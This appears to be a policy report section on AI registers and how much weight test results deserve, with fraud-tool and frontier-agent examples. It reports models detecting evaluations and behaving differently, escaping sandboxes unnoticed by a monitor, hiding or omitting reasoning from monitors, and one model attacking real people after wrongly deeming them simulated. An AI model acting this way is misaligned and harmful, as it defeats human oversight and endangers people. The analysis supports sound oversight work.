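A test is weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studies their monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster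 than they had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts, and that OpenAI found its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning after researchers told them about a monitor.

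The 96% does not mean that Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour that often. A better guide is Anthropic's own audit, in which investigators judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The pseudonymous writer cheema, who examined the audit in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An official who read "passed all safety tests" in a register could not tell how much to discount the result.

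AISI also tested whether models could escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The model refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused that often in the weakest sandbox too, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

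Monitors that read a model's reasoning are also becoming less effective. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out parts of their written reasoning when researchers ask them to, though AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

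A failed test remains strong evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

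Good behaviour in a test deserves less weight than bad behaviour, because a model that detects signs of a test may behave better than usual. An authority could therefore restrict a deployment because of one failed test, but should not let a risky deployment continue only because the model passed its tests.

Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need to look inside a model to counter its awareness of tests. A register should therefore record how much access the testers had. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. An entry that said only "externally reviewed" would not distinguish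 this fairly light review from months of testing with full access.

Anthropic may not know how serious the problem is either. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

### A benefits-fraud scoring tool

Suppose a benefits office uses a tool that scores each claim from 0 to 100 for signs of fraud. The office stops a payment if the score is above 80 and a caseworker agrees. The supplier updates the tool once a year.

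An official can use the supply contract to confirm who operates the tool, but tracing a complaint also requires knowing the tool's settings at the time of the decision. Suppose the office lowers the threshold for flagging people from 80 to 70 on 1 May, and a claimant loses a payment on 12 May. The model has not changed, so its fingerprint still matches the register, but the tool now flags many more people. The register therefore has to record the threshold and the date it changed.

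When an authority chooses whom to inspect, it needs the right measure of error. Suppose the office handles 200,000 claims a year and 1% are fraudulent. The tool flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones:

| | Claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Honest | 198,000 | 3,960 |
| Total | 200,000 | 5,560 |

The tool is right about 98% of all claims, but 71% of the people it flags are honest (3,960 ÷ 5,560). If the register required an "accuracy" figure, the office could truthfully enter 98%, and the tool would look harmless. The register should therefore require the share of flags that are wrong.

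The authority then has to decide whether the caseworkers' review is good enough to let the tool continue. Logs can show that a caseworker opened every case, but not that the review corrected anything, so investigators who cannot see the scores should examine a random sample of past flags in full. If they find that about 71% were wrong while caseworkers had rejected only 4%, the review is failing to protect most of the people who were wrongly flagged.

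In that case the authority could forbid the office to use a score as grounds for stopping payments, but let fraud investigators use the scores to decide which claims to look at first. Claimants would keep receiving money during an investigation. Suspending the whole tool would make sense only if the scores turned out to be useless or discriminatory.

A simple scoring tool cannot detect a test and gives the same claim the same score whether an auditor or a caseworker enters it. Repeated tests are therefore much better evidence about such a tool than about a frontier model. The caseworkers may well behave differently when observed, so the investigators should look at past decisions.

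### A frontier agent that changes every month

Suppose a payments company lets a frontier agent fix faults in its live software, and the agent's developer releases a new version every month. The company says in its register entry that a second AI model watches the agent and blocks unauthorised actions.

Both companies need an entry, because the developer knows the model and the payments company knows what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent deletes customer records on 14 March, investigators have to find out which version did it. The date alone may not be enough, because developers may introduce a new version gradually, so only a fifth of that day's requests could have gone to it. A signed fingerprint of the version in the log of each action would identify it.

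The agent's powers matter more than its size in deciding whom to inspect. Monthly updates might never exceed the 20% trigger, but inspectors should put the company near the top of their list because the agent has access to live payment software.

Relying on the monitor is the hardest part. If a full test takes three weeks and a new version arrives every month, the result is valid for about a week. A twice-yearly confirmation would be out of date most of the time. The monitor's past success rate may also no longer apply, even if only the agent changes, since AISI found that recent models escaped detection more often than earlier ones.

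The company could keep a tested version for six months and accept only urgent security fixes during that time, each with a short test. It would miss some improvements and keep known flaws for longer. It would also need a contract that requires the developer to keep the old version available, because developers often replace models without notice, according to Reuel and colleagues.

A limit that does not depend on how the model behaves is a better foundation. The company could keep the customer database password from the agent and have ordinary software reject any transfer above £100. An inspector can test such limits directly, and they stay in place when the model changes. They can also fail, as Anthropic's accidental internet connection showed, so the company should try to break through them with every new version of the model.

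The authority could let the deployment continue because of those limits and treat the monitor as an extra precaution. If the company installed an untested version, the agent would lose its access to live software and could only suggest repairs until somebody tested that version. This would let a useful but not fully trusted system keep working while reducing the damage it could do.

### Cost, trade secrets and security

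Operators already complain about the cost of AI rules. Marino and Lane cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of a system's cost, or reach €400,000 for some types of system. A register would account for only part of that, since the figures cover all the Act's duties, but fully checking every deployment would still be expensive.

Few deployments need a specialist examination. Suppose a country has 10,000 registered deployments. Software compares every entry with other records, auditors spend five working days on each of 300 deployments, and specialists spend 60 working days on each of the 40 where an authority relies on a safeguard. That is 3,900 working days a year, or about 18 full-time staff. Linked entries would also save operators money, because 500 councils that buy the same assistant could link to one description of its model instead of each writing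 their own.

Trade secrecy is a stronger objection, since a useful entry may include test results, security measures and details of how a model works. McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly everything confidential and let the public look up only whether a developer had registered a model. They fear that publishing the rest could help competitors, speed up a race between developers, or show criminals how to misuse a model. They also point out that a private register would be quicker to set up, because it would face less public scrutiny and less resistance from AI companies.

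The main weakness of a private register is that fewer people scrutinize it. If only the regulator can read an entry, nobody outside can correct it or notice that the regulator never checked it. China's filings have this problem. But outsiders could seldom test the confidential fields in a frontier model's entry anyway. A checked entry that only regulators can read is therefore more useful for deciding about a deployment than an unchecked public one, provided somebody also checks the regulator.

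Parliament's auditors could re-examine a random sample of confidential entries and publish the error rate. The declarant should have no veto over the result. The public part of an entry could still give the operator, the purpose and the outcome of the check, for example: "Payment limit and model version checked on 4 May. Accuracy not checked. Expires when the version changes." This reveals no trade secret, and a hospital or bank considering buying the system would learn much more from it than from a logo.

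The registrar could also publish a digital fingerprint (a hash) of each confidential entry, adding random text to the entry first so that nobody could guess its contents from the hash. After an accident, a court could use the hash to confirm that neither the developer nor the regulator had altered the entry.

Security is a reason to limit what the register holds. A central list of permissions and known weaknesses would attract hackers, and anyone who stole it would learn which systems to attack first. The model can stay with its developer. Reuel and colleagues describe how trusted execution environments could let outside testers run tests on a model without seeing it unencrypted, although this work is at an early stage. The most sensitive test results could also stay on the developer's premises, where inspectors with security clearance would read them and compare them with a fingerprint in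 the register.

That arrangement works for planned inspections but is too slow for emergencies. If an agent is deleting records at three in the morning, an official cannot wait for permission to enter a building. The register itself should therefore contain, under strong protection, the system's version and permissions, the way to switch it off and an emergency telephone number, even if everything else stays with the developer.
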